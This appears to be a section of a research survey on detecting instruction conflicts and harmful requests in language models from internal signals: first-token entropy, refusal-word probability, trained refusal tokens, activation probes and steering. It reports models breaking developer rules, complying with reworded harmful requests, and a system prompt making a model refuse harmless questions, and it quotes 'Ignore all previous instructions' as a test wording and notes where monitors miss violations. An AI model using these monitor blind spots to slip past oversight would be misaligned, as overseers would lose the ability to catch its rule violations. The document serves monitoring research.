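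The competition between rules was much clearer when Jiao and colleagues looked at the probabilities of the two answers. They asked the model to name the rule and applied the logit lens. At the latest layer they show, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one 0 when all the examples were clean. With one corrupted example, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22. The examples all have equal rank, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the instruction hierarchy. Still, the result suggests tracking the probabilities of the tokens that each side of a conflict makes more likely, instead of the entropy over the whole vocabulary.

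Contradictory or incomplete problems may not raise entropy if the model does not treat them as open to more than one reading. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *FLOWEDIT* that current models either reject mathematical problems whose conditions cannot all be true or silently commit to one reading. They trained small Qwen models to list each consistent reading with its own answer. Just after a new reading begins, entropy stayed higher in the trained Qwen3-4B than in the untrained version. The gap grew with the number of readings and disappeared when the problem had only one.

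*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports something similar for questions with missing information. In a geometry problem that lacked a necessary condition, the untrained model assumed the missing facts and continued with low entropy. After training to recognise such gaps and decline to answer, its average entropy on incomplete questions was considerably higher. In both studies, faulty prompts led to higher entropy only after training had taught the model to keep considering the alternatives. With instruction conflicts, too, entropy may depend more on whether the model has registered the conflict than on whether one exists. It would then miss the cases in which the model has lost track of the developer's rule.

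### Comparing distributions with and without each instruction

A better test would measure how each instruction changes the model's probabilities. The researcher keeps the same request, a list of Sunday trains to Lyon, and runs the model four times: with neither format instruction, with only the user's, with only the developer's, and with both. A neutral sentence of similar length replaces each missing instruction to keep the prompt length about the same. As a control, the researcher uses a user instruction that the model can follow in JSON, such as listing the trains by departure time.

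The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison. Each is the probability that the answer opens with a brace, assuming for simplicity that the only other possible opening is "There".

| Instructions present | User asks for prose | User asks for departure order |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| User's only | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Developer's only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.98 |

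When both instructions are present, the entropy is 0.10 nats whether the model violates the hierarchy (first column) or obeys it (second column). Two comparisons between rows distinguish these cases.

The first comparison tests for a conflict by measuring how far the user's instruction alone lowers the probability of the opening that the developer's rule requires. The measure is log *P*₀(brace) − log *P*ᵤ(brace), where *P*₀ is the distribution with neither instruction and *P*ᵤ is the distribution with only the user's. It is log(0.05/0.001), or 3.9, in the conflict and zero in the control. The result does not depend on which instruction the model would follow. Comparing the developer's instruction alone with the user's alone can mislead, because those two distributions differ greatly in both the conflict and the control merely because the model writes prose by default.

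The second comparison measures how much the user's instruction changes the answer once the developer's is in place. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the output distribution with only the developer's instruction and *q* is the distribution with both. The divergence is 3.7 nats in the conflict and zero in the control. It would detect a confident violation, which entropy cannot do. If the model resolved the conflict correctly, the divergence would stay near zero while the first measure remained high.

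The four runs could also reveal a rule that has stopped working, like the English-only rule that Gemma 4 stopped following in Kariyappa and Suh's longer conversations. If adding the developer's rule to a long conversation barely changed the output distribution even without an opposing request, the model would be breaking the rule because it had lost it, rather than because it preferred the user's request.

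The first token is enough only for rules that affect how an answer begins. For other rules, the researcher could take a complete answer that obeys the developer and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each of the four conditions. Reasoning models may settle the format in the trace, so each condition would need several sampled traces. The test would also need a same-channel control to rule out an effect of order alone.

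The method is hard to use as a live monitor because someone has to find the two instructions before removing them, and in real traffic that is a large part of the detection problem. It would be mainly useful on prompts written for research, where the instructions are known. There it could show whether the entropy from a single ordinary run rises with either measure. A rise would be the first direct evidence that entropy responds to instruction conflicts.

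## Probability placed on refusal words

A monitor can add up the probability of particular words instead of measuring entropy. Researchers have mostly done this for words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Cannot". The refusal mass is the total probability of those words at the start of the answer.

A model can answer a request after coming close to refusing it. Suppose a user asks the travel assistant how to travel on a friend's rail pass. The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 and "You" 0.70. The software picks "You", and the answer shows no sign that the model might have refused. For a question about the first train to Lyon, "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.0001. The probability on refusal words therefore distinguishes the two requests even though the model answers both.

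Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, introduced this approach as a way to detect toxic prompts. They defined two versions of the signal. For the sampled probability of refusal, the software generates *N* answers to a prompt *x* and counts those that begin with a known refusal phrase:

PoR(*x*) = (number of refusals among the *N* answers) / *N*

The first-token sum uses the model's probabilities directly:

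PoRT(*x*) = Σₜ *p*(*t* | *x*)

where *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the answer begins with token *t*, and the sum runs over a list of refusal words.

The sampled version needs *N* = 100 answers to each prompt. The first-token sum, like entropy, uses probabilities the model already computes. It also has no sampling error, whereas a hundred samples will usually miss a refusal with a probability of one in a thousand.

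Hu and colleagues compared the sampled refusal rate with the probability of refusal words on Llama 2, using 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages to a chatbot. With each score split at its median and "Sorry" as the only refusal word, the two scores classified 86% of the prompts the same way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the sampled refusal rate detected none of the toxic prompts. Llama 2 apparently refused some harmless prompts in all 100 samples, so any threshold that excluded them also excluded every toxic prompt. The logit of "I" alone detected 31% of the toxic prompts at the same false-positive rate.

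### MULI

The full method, Moderation Using LLM Introspection (MULI), replaces the hand-picked list with the whole vocabulary. It converts the probability of every possible first token to log-odds, rescales each to a common mean and spread, and takes a weighted sum:

score(*x*) = *b* + Σₜ *w*ₜ · norm(ln *p*ₜ − ln(1 − *p*ₜ))

Logistic regression learns the weights *w*ₜ and the constant *b* from labelled prompts. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushes most of them to nearly zero, so relatively few tokens affect the score. Unlike Candogan and colleagues' jailbreak classifier, MULI keeps track of which token each probability belongs to.

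When Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on log-odds instead of raw probabilities, the share of toxic prompts it caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 0.28% to 42.54%. Most refusal words presumably have tiny probabilities even on toxic prompts, and the difference between one in a million and one in ten thousand is negligible on a linear scale.

The table gives the share of toxic prompts caught at that 0.1% rate. LlamaGuard is a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text, and OpenAI's moderation service is a commercial classifier.

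| Detector | ToxicChat (%) | LMSYS-Chat-1M (%) | OpenAI's moderation test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI trained on ToxicChat | 42.54 | 31.31 | 24.90 |
| MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M | 33.43 | 66.85 | 25.86 |
| LlamaGuard | 5.25 | 7.29 | 14.56 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 6.08 | 63.74 | 15.13 |

The ToxicChat test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.1% allows only four or five false alarms, and a few odd prompts could change these figures a lot. MULI also has a larger area under the precision-recall curve, a measure less sensitive to a few prompts, at 0.913 against 0.701 for LlamaGuard. With training on a different dataset, the share MULI caught on LMSYS-Chat-1M fell by more than half, and OpenAI's service did twice as well. Hu and colleagues describe the loss from training on a different dataset as slight, which understates the drop on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

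MULI's accuracy also depended on the model that supplied the probabilities. At the same false-positive rate on ToxicChat, it caught 46.1% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 13B, 28.7% with Llama 3 8B and 9.4% with GPT-2. Detection was better with models that were more resistant to human-written jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation that safety training makes a refusal more likely on toxic prompts even when the model goes on to answer. Compressing Llama 2 7B to lower numerical precision cut the detection rate from 43.9% to 18.2%, so an operator can't assume that a detector will work as well after a change in how the model is served.

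The probability of refusal words contributes to MULI's score but doesn't fully determine it. GPT-2 had no safety training, yet MULI caught more toxic prompts with GPT-2's first-token probabilities than LlamaGuard did at this threshold, though fewer at looser ones. Part of what MULI learns must therefore be the topic or style of the prompt. After training on all of ToxicChat, MULI's weights for "Unable" and "Cannot" were in the top 1%, but its weight for "Sorry" was in the range where weights are usually close to zero.

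### Requests that the model answers

A monitor is most useful when the model is about to answer a request it should refuse. Hu and colleagues did not report how often Llama 2 would have refused the prompts that MULI caught. Later work has tested this more directly.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) added up the probabilities that each of 15 open-weight models gave to eight words as the first token of its answer. The words were four apologetic openers plus "I", "As", "No" and "My". The sum predicted each model's own refusals well, with ROC areas between 0.85 and 0.95 among harmful prompts and between 0.78 and 0.97 among harmless ones.

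The next test used 1,712 harmful requests reworded to look innocent and 536 harmless ones reworded or wrapped to look suspicious. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag the same share of harmless requests, the refusal mass caught 31.4% of the harmful ones, so an operator would have done just as well by waiting to see whether the model refused. It caught only about 6% of the harmful requests that the model answered.

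Wording that persuades a model to answer likely also lowers the probability of a refusal. Models refused 65% of the harmful requests when the rewording changed only surface features such as spelling or dialect, but 5% when it added a legitimate-sounding purpose. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same pattern with 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect versions. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones, and most of the newly answered requests received a harmful reply. A measure of refusal taken from the model's activations was also lower on the requests it answered. All seven monitors Karne tested caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

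Neither study tested MULI's learned weights, which might recover more than a sum over eight words. But both studies undermine the general claim that a model's near-refusals reveal the harmful requests it answers. The evidence better supports using the refusal mass as an early estimate of whether the model will refuse.

Other first-token signals have proved sensitive to the text before the request. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used only the probability of the most likely first token, whatever that token was, and expected it to be lower on jailbreaks. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 for one attack on Llama 2 13B but 0.05 for another on Vicuna 13B, where the model was almost always more confident in its first token on the jailbreaks.

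Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by putting a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before the request and rescaling the logits with a tuned temperature. On Vicuna 7B, the added sentence alone raised the area for the same attack from 0.16 to 0.79, while the temperature alone raised it only to 0.17. A developer's system message could well have a similar effect here, and it could have one on the classifier by Candogan and colleagues too.

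*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach that replaces refusal words with numerical grades. It has the model grade the request and uses the logits of the possible grades, combining a score for how malicious the request looks with one for how benign it looks. An operator could have the model grade conflicts between instructions in the same way, but this would add a grading step, whereas the probabilities of refusal words are already computed when the model generates its answer.

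### When refusal and conflict come apart

All of these experiments concern harm. A conflict between two instructions about format, language or length gives the model no reason to refuse, and models rarely do. *IHEval* (2025) classified how several models failed when instructions conflicted. For formatting rules, 87% of the failed answers followed only the lower-ranked instruction, and 3% followed neither, the category that includes refusals. The share that followed neither was 1% for both language tasks and tool use.

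These figures don't prove that the refusal mass was low. IHEval's models always wrote their most likely token, so a refusal with a probability of 0.4 would never have appeared. Under ordinary sampling, the average refusal rate equals the average probability of refusal, so a low rate would show that the probability was low. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gives related evidence from models told to adopt two incompatible personas of equal rank. Half of their answers mentioned no tension, 43% mentioned some tension, and only 7% stated that the personas were incompatible. The models usually went ahead with the task, although they could identify the conflict and raised it 96% of the time when asked directly.

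Refusals in such cases are uncommon, but they do occur. The scoring code in *How Language Models Choose Sides* allows for them even when the instructions conflict over formal versus casual tone, and it scores a bare refusal there as halfway between the two instructions.

A developer's rule can also cause a model to refuse a harmless request. In *COSMIC* (2025), a system message told the model to answer every prompt with "I can't fulfill that request", and the model declined to name the three primary colours. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests more realistic cases, in which a product has a restricted purpose and the correct response to an off-topic question is to refuse.

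The table applies this to the travel assistant. The last column contains predictions, because none of the refusal-mass experiments above varied a developer's rule.

| Developer's rule and user's request | Do they conflict? | Expected refusal mass |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only; user asks for prose | Yes | Low, whichever instruction the model follows |
| Travel questions only; user asks for tax advice | Yes | High if the model obeys the developer, low if it does not |
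| No relevant rule; user asks for ransomware | No | High |
| JSON only; user asks for ransomware as JSON | No | Low at the first token, which is a brace |
| No relevant rule; user asks for a train's live position, which the model cannot look up | No | Raised |
| No relevant rule; user asks for Sunday trains | No | Low |

In the tax example, the model should refuse. A high refusal mass would show that it was about to obey the developer, while a violation would have a low refusal mass. An operator who treated high values as a warning would block the correct refusals and let the violations through. To catch the violations, the monitor would have to raise an alarm when a topic ban applied and the refusal mass was low, so it would first need to detect that the question was off-topic.

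OffTopicEval includes a prompt that tells the model to focus on the system message, decide whether to respond to the user, and begin with "Yes" or "No". With this prompt, the probability of "No" would measure refusal under the developer's rules, with much less ambiguity about wording. It would still miss the JSON conflict, because the travel assistant should answer that user, only in a different format.

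### What breaks the first-token reading

As the ransomware request in JSON shows, a required opening can hide a refusal that comes later. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined hazardous questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had to answer with a letter, the probability of a refusal opening stayed near zero at every layer, even for questions that they refused in open-ended form. In that case the format prevented the refusal as well as hiding it. With JSON, the model can still refuse inside a field, but a monitor would have to check the first word of that field for the refusal.

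Reasoning models pose a different problem, because their first token usually begins the reasoning trace. Mishra and colleagues turned reasoning off for two of their Qwen models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) shows why measuring the probability of refusal before the trace can mislead. It selected prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the answers was at least 0.43 across traces, but averaged no more than 0.03 once the trace was fixed. Before the trace, the probability of refusal on such a prompt averages over the outcomes of the possible traces. After the trace, it should be close to 0 or 1, which makes it a good predictor of the answer but removes most of the near-refusals that the method was meant to detect.

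Even in ordinary chat, the word "I" is an ambiguous sign of refusal. In *SDialog*, Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless ones, the most likely token was "Here", averaging 0.26. "I" was therefore a good proxy for refusal on those prompts. But the travel assistant may well begin an answer with "I found three trains", so there a high probability for "I" could just mean that the search had worked.

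A longer opening removes much of the ambiguity. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of the three-token opening "I can't", which accounts for about 88% of refusals by Llama 3.2 3B in its data. The calculation has to include both the straight and the curly apostrophe, since they are different tokens. Even so, the ROC area was only 0.764. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) extends the sum to a list of whole phrases:

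*P*(refuse | *x*) = Σ_y Πₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

Here *y* is a phrase such as "I'm not able", *y*ₜ is its *t*-th token, and the product multiplies the probability of each token given those before it. If "I" has a probability of 0.30 and "cannot" follows it with a probability of 0.01, "I cannot" adds 0.003 to the sum, whereas a first-token list would count 0.30. No phrase on the list should begin with another phrase on the list, because the sum would then count some answers twice. The model also has to process each phrase after the prompt, so this signal takes more computation than a first-token sum but less than sampling full answers.

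Another option is to generate a few tokens and check them as they arrive. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this to stop high temperatures from weakening refusals. The software first follows the model's most likely tokens and stops as soon as the text no longer matches any known refusal opening. For example, the check would continue after "I" but end after "I found". It added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time when the model did not refuse. However, the check gives a yes-or-no result, so it discards near-refusals. A softer version that continued when refusal words were merely likely helped on only one of three datasets.

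Their results also show that a refusal can depend on temperature. In ten samples at temperature 2, models gave at least one coherent answer to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused when always choosing the most likely token. Refusal mass readings, like entropy readings, are comparable only if they are taken at the same temperature.

Some refusals contain no standard phrase. When asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, Qwen3 8B began, "There is no credible scientific evidence to support the claim". Mishra and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 3B tended to refuse by changing the subject, while OLMoE put "As an AI" before answers that complied. An English word list would also miss refusals in other languages. In a language conflict from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a model that the researchers had steered by altering its activations began with "Je suis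 désolé", French for "I am sorry".

These problems also affect the labels used to test refusal mass. *INSEP* (2026) compared a keyword matcher with a language-model judge on answers to 500 harmful prompts. The two agreed on 88% of prompts for one safety-trained model and 65% for another. Some disagreements came from evasive replies that the keyword matcher missed, and others came from the judge's mistakes.

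A reply may also comply only in part. Mishra and colleagues had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that their keyword matcher had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals phrased without the keywords. The matcher also counted some partial answers as refusals. When the request came with a persuasive justification, only 17 of 39 replies counted as refusals actually refused, and the others often apologised and then gave some help. *Refusal Steering* (2025) treats heavy hypothetical framing and moral lecturing as a kind of refusal, though neither has to begin with a refusal word.

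When instructions conflict, a correct answer may begin with an apology. IHEval accepts replies that open with a line such as "I'm sorry, but I can only extract verbs from your message", provided the verbs follow. In such a reply, the model declines the user's instruction and follows the developer's, as intended, but a first-token monitor would count the apology as a refusal.

### Trained refusal tokens

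A developer who can fine-tune the model can avoid much of the guesswork about refusal wording by training it to use a dedicated refusal token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added two special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, one for refusals and one for ordinary answers. They put the appropriate token at the start of every training response, so the model learned to write it before the answer. At runtime, the software reads the probability of the refusal token and inserts the token if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold *T*. The inserted token becomes part of the text and makes the model more likely to refuse, so adjusting *T* also changes how often the model refuses.

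In one example from Jain and colleagues, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", a book by H. G. Wells. With a low threshold, the model writes the refusal token and corrects the mistake, but with a high one it writes the answer token and invents a date. They count the correction as a refusal because they use the term for any failure to accept a request as it stands.

They also trained separate tokens for five kinds of refusal, covering unsafe requests, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat the model as human. The software can apply a threshold to some of these tokens and suppress others. This would let the travel company distinguish a request for ransomware from a request for a train's live position, which a single refusal probability cannot do.

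The training data included about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 hard negatives, which improved the trade-off between correct and false refusals. Even after this training, the token may not match the answer. A model can write the refusal token and then comply, so Jain and colleagues had another language model judge the answers directly.

None of the five categories covers instruction conflicts, but a developer could train a token for them in the same way. It would come before the opening brace, so the JSON rule would not hide it, and the software could remove it before passing the answer on. The training data would need hard negatives, such as the request for "plain English", and long conversations, in which models tend to follow the developer's rule less reliably.

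## Activation probes read before the answer begins

Summing the probabilities of refusal words detects only the wordings on the list, and a trained refusal token requires fine-tuning. A probe has neither limitation and can learn any property given enough labelled examples. For example, it could predict whether the travel assistant is about to follow the developer's JSON rule or the user's request for prose. In the most detailed test so far, a probe predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy before the model had written anything, compared with 80% for a classifier given only surface facts about each prompt.

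### Training a probe on the last prompt token

Researchers usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is normally part of the marker that opens the model's turn. That state can reflect everything in both messages but none of the answer, which *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason for choosing the position. A hidden state taken later, just after an opening brace, would trivially reveal the answer's format.

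For the travel assistant, a researcher would train a probe in four steps:

1. Write several thousand prompts in which the developer's and user's instructions conflict, run the model on each, and save the hidden state *h* at the last prompt token for every layer.
2. Let the model answer, and use code to label each prompt 1 if the answer follows only the developer's rule and 0 if it follows only the user's.
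3. Set some of the prompts aside. On the rest, find the weights *w* and constant *b* for which 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))) best matches the labels. This formula gives the predicted probability that the developer's rule wins.
4. Measure the accuracy on the prompts set aside, and repeat for each layer.

The product *w*·*h* is the sum of each number in the hidden state multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction the state lies.

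A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on too few examples can fit even random labels perfectly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* guards against this by compressing 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting, using a compression learned only from the training prompts. Other studies penalise large weights or check that accuracy falls to chance when they shuffle the labels. Even a sound probe shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information, not that the model uses that information when it writes the answer.

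### Predicting the winner or detecting the conflict

Every prompt in the steps above contains a conflict, so the probe learns to predict which instruction the model will follow, but not to recognise when there is no conflict. If a traveller asks for the Sunday trains in order of departure, which the model can easily list in JSON, the probe will still output a probability that "the developer wins", and that probability could be anything. The two main studies of system–user conflicts both use this design, so neither provides a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic.

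To detect whether a prompt contains a conflict, a probe would need to be trained with prompts whose instructions are compatible as a separate class. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains such a probe for a related problem, contradictions between a model's sources of knowledge. The probe has four outputs, one for no conflict and three for different kinds of contradiction. No published study appears to have trained a probe like this for conflicts between system and user instructions.

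The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask a model directly whether an instruction contains a conflict, which *ConInstruct* (2025) tested. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.3%. Several open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse than random guessing on most types of conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when the two conflicting constraints were of the same kind but only 74.6% when they were of different kinds. A presence probe would have to compete with these scores, though it could cost much less per request.

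*PRISM* (2026) argues that no single label is enough, and that an instruction monitor should recover all the instructions from the activations in natural language. This would suit the travel company better than a score, because the company could see which two instructions conflicted.

### Forty-one pairs of opposing rules

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon and colleagues wrote 41 pairs of mutually exclusive rules, such as JSON or plain English, English or Spanish, bulleted or numbered lists, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Code checks which rule an answer follows. The researchers revised the code for 19 pairs after inspecting samples of answers.

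They tested each pair under four conditions, shown here for the JSON pair.

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | JSON rule | Task only |
| B | None | JSON rule and task |
| C (the conflict) | JSON rule | Plain-English rule and task |
| D (same-channel control) | None | Both rules and task |

The researchers tested each pair in both directions, with 50 tasks. For condition C, they also combined five wordings of the system message with five of the user's, ranging from a polite plea to "Ignore all previous instructions". This gave 114,800 prompts per model, of which 102,500 contained a conflict between the system and user messages.

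All eight models followed a lone rule at least 94% of the time, so the rules were easy to follow. When rules conflicted, the share of answers that followed only the system's rule ranged from 10% to 96%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a same-channel control to measure how much of this comes from the system message itself. They took the share of plainly worded conflicts in which models followed the system's rule over the user's, and subtracted the share in which models followed the first rule over the second when both were in the user's message.

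| Model | Effect of using the system message (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

On the last three models, moving a rule from the user's message to the system message would make the model less likely to follow it over a conflicting one. Gemma 3's chat template has no separate system role and merges the system text into the user's turn, which probably explains why the rule's placement made almost no difference on that model. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" reduced compliance to 2% or less on both Llama models, but the top three models in the table showed no comparable drop.

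The probing experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which obeyed the system message least. Balp-Straffon and colleagues kept only the answers that followed exactly one rule, then discarded most of those that followed the user's rule to get an even split. The best probe, at layer 26, had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each outcome, so guessing scores 0.5. With shuffled labels, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498.

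### What the metadata baseline leaves out

Chance is too weak a baseline because some rules win far more often than others. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained a metadata baseline, a classifier that received only the pair's identity, the two wordings and the direction. It reached 0.80, so the hidden state appears to add 17 percentage points.

This control is valuable, and other probing studies use similar ones. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, with a ROC area of 0.881 against 0.657 for prompt length alone. The study also subtracts the part of each hidden-state value that prompt length linearly predicts. Researchers could do the same with the metadata of instruction conflicts.

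The 17 points may still overstate what the hidden state adds, because the baseline sums separate weights for the pair and the direction and so cannot represent combinations of the two. Suppose a model always prefers plain English to JSON and bulleted lists to numbered ones. If the system message asks for JSON in the first pair and bullets in the second, the model follows the user in the first and the system message in the second. Reversing the direction reverses both results. Pair and direction together determine every outcome, but logistic regression with a separate weight for each would do no better than chance. Real models do have such preferences, such as the preference for lowercase that Geng and colleagues found.

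The replication on Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b also points this way. Its probes remained accurate when trained and tested at the same token position, including the end of the system message. At that point the model hasn't read the user's message, so the hidden state can't contain a decision about which message to follow. It can, however, reveal exactly which rule the developer wrote, which in this benchmark also determines the opposing rule. A fairer baseline would give the classifier the exact rule in each message, not just the pair and a direction.

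The best scores for the same two models are weaker evidence for prediction before the answer than they appear, because both came from generated tokens. Qwen's best balanced accuracy, 0.951, came from the last generated token, when the hidden state can already reflect the answer's language or format. The best score for gpt-oss-20b, 0.930, came from the first generated token. The metadata baselines were 0.750 and 0.770.

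Probes also transferred poorly between categories of rules on both models. A probe trained on one category and tested on another averaged 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. Even within a category the averages were only 0.68 and 0.65, so part of the high pooled accuracy may come from telling the categories apart. For example, a travel company that trained a probe on language conflicts could expect it to do poorly at detecting a user's objection to JSON.

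### Why three accurate probes disagree

Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted their probes in three ways. The simplest takes the average hidden state when the system wins, *μ*₁, and subtracts the average when the user wins, *μ*₀. The second multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary within each outcome and how they vary together:

*θ* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

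The third is logistic regression. Their best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92 respectively.

The directions had little in common. Cosine similarity is 1 or −1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ignoring sign, the average across layers was 0.02 between the first and second methods, 0.07 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third.

An invented example with a two-number hidden state shows how this can happen. When the system wins, the first number averages 20 units higher, with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averages 1 unit higher, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first method uses the difference of averages, (20, 1), which lies almost entirely along the first number. The second method divides each difference by the variance, giving (0.2, 16), which lies almost entirely along the second. If the numbers vary independently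 and follow normal distributions, the first probe is right 84% of the time and the second 99%, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.06.

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers that can be traded off in this way, so many directions can separate the same two groups. The three probes trained by Balp-Straffon and colleagues have different boundaries that happen to classify most prompts alike. They describe the three directions as perpendicular to the same boundary, but a flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction.

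### From reading a direction to changing the answer

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether any of these directions affects the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to Llama's hidden states while the model is writing. They used four pairs of rules (JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, "Hello" or "Greetings") and generated 768 answers for each setting. Without steering, 13.2% of the coherent answers followed the system's rule.

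| Direction added at layer 12 | Strength | System's rule won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One pair's logistic-regression probe | 5 | 11 to 26 |
| Average of the four pairs' probes | 5 | 39.5 |
| Average of the four pairs' probes | 7 | 53.0 |

The covariance-adjusted direction separated the outcomes best on these four pairs, but steering with it achieved only 15.6% and produced refusals and repetition. The invented example suggests a plausible explanation, though it is untested on Llama. The direction gives more weight to numbers that barely vary, because they are precise indicators. Raising the second number by one unit moves it four standard deviations, probably outside the range the later layers normally receive, while the first number hardly changes. If the later layers set the format based on the first number, steering damages the text without changing the format.

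Averaging the four probes may help because it strengthens what they share and weakens what is specific to one pair. It does not work everywhere, since two of the eight arrangements stayed near zero, including the travel company's case, in which the system message requires JSON and the user wants plain English. When the system message required plain English and the user wanted JSON, the model followed the system message 85% of the time.

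The researchers counted only coherent text when scoring, because in one setting 27.6% of answers seemed to follow the system's rule but 98.3% were repetition loops. The scoring code still misjudged some coherent text. A steered model told to write about saving money in the present tense switched to the future ("You will not be able to find any practical ways"), and the code accepted this because it found no past-tense verbs.

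### The decision signal in *Who is In Charge?*

*Who is In Charge?*, an earlier study by Siqi Zeng, also probed Llama 3.1 8B at the last prompt token. Zeng expanded the conflicts from Geng and colleagues to 120,000 prompts covering language, word count, sentence count, and the use and frequency of keywords. Some prompts put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message. The rest put both in the user's message and attached a social ranking, such as a CEO's demand against an intern's, *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority against a minority.

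The probes predicted whether the answer would follow the higher-ranked rule, the lower-ranked rule or neither. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.89 in all settings, and accuracy rose steeply up to about layer 10 of the model's 32. Zeng concluded that the model encodes its decision early and that the signal is stronger for system–user conflicts than for social ones.

Those areas look better than they are because the outcomes were unbalanced and Zeng used a micro-average, which pools the scores for all three classes before computing the area. Suppose the user's rule wins 80% of the time, the system's 10% and neither 10%. A classifier that returned those shares as its scores for every prompt would have a micro-averaged area of 0.85. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system's rule about 10% of the time. Social conflicts had more evenly divided outcomes, which could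 explain part of the apparent difference in signal strength. Zeng also reports no metadata baseline, so the areas don't show how much the hidden state improves on knowing only the type of rule.

The probe directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another, while the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to all of them. This suggests that the model handles the two kinds differently. Near-zero cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found it between directions that three methods produced from the same prompts. Zeng's comparison is more convincing because it used one method and the social directions were similar. But the system–user prompts also differed in which message contained the rules. Zeng had no same-channel control without social cues, so the result could reflect that difference instead of rank.

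Zeng also tried steering system–user prompts with the average difference between social and system–user hidden states. The effect did not depend on which request came from the system and which came from the user. When the system message required the word "like" at least ten times, steering produced 20 uses. When the system message required fewer than two uses and the user wanted ten, the same steering produced 339.

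### What "conflict detection" means in logit attribution

To find out how the two rules compete, Zeng measured how much each one contributed to the first token of the answer. A transformer's attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current position, and each head has an attention weight that determines how much it takes from each token. The direct contribution of a rule *S* to the predicted token's logit is

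*C*(*S*) = Σₜ Σₕ *a*ₕₜ (*o*ₕₜ · *u*)

where *t* runs over the tokens of the rule and *h* over all heads in all layers. The weight *a*ₕₜ is the attention that head *h* gives to token *t*, *o*ₕₜ is what the head would write if it took information from that token alone, and *u* is the direction that raises the predicted token's logit.

Zeng calls it conflict detection when one rule raises the logit and the other lowers it. This happened in 25.61% of system–user cases and 16.42% of conflicts between a majority and a minority.

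The name assumes that opposite signs appear because the rules are incompatible. Zeng tested no compatible rules, so the results don't show whether their signs would agree more often. A request to sort trains by departure time is compatible with the JSON rule, but it might well have the opposite sign on the first token in a quarter of cases too. Every prompt in both groups contained a contradiction, so the difference between 25.61% and 16.42% can't reflect a difference in the number of conflicts. If opposite signs did detect contradictions, the method missed about three quarters of them in one group and five sixths in the other.

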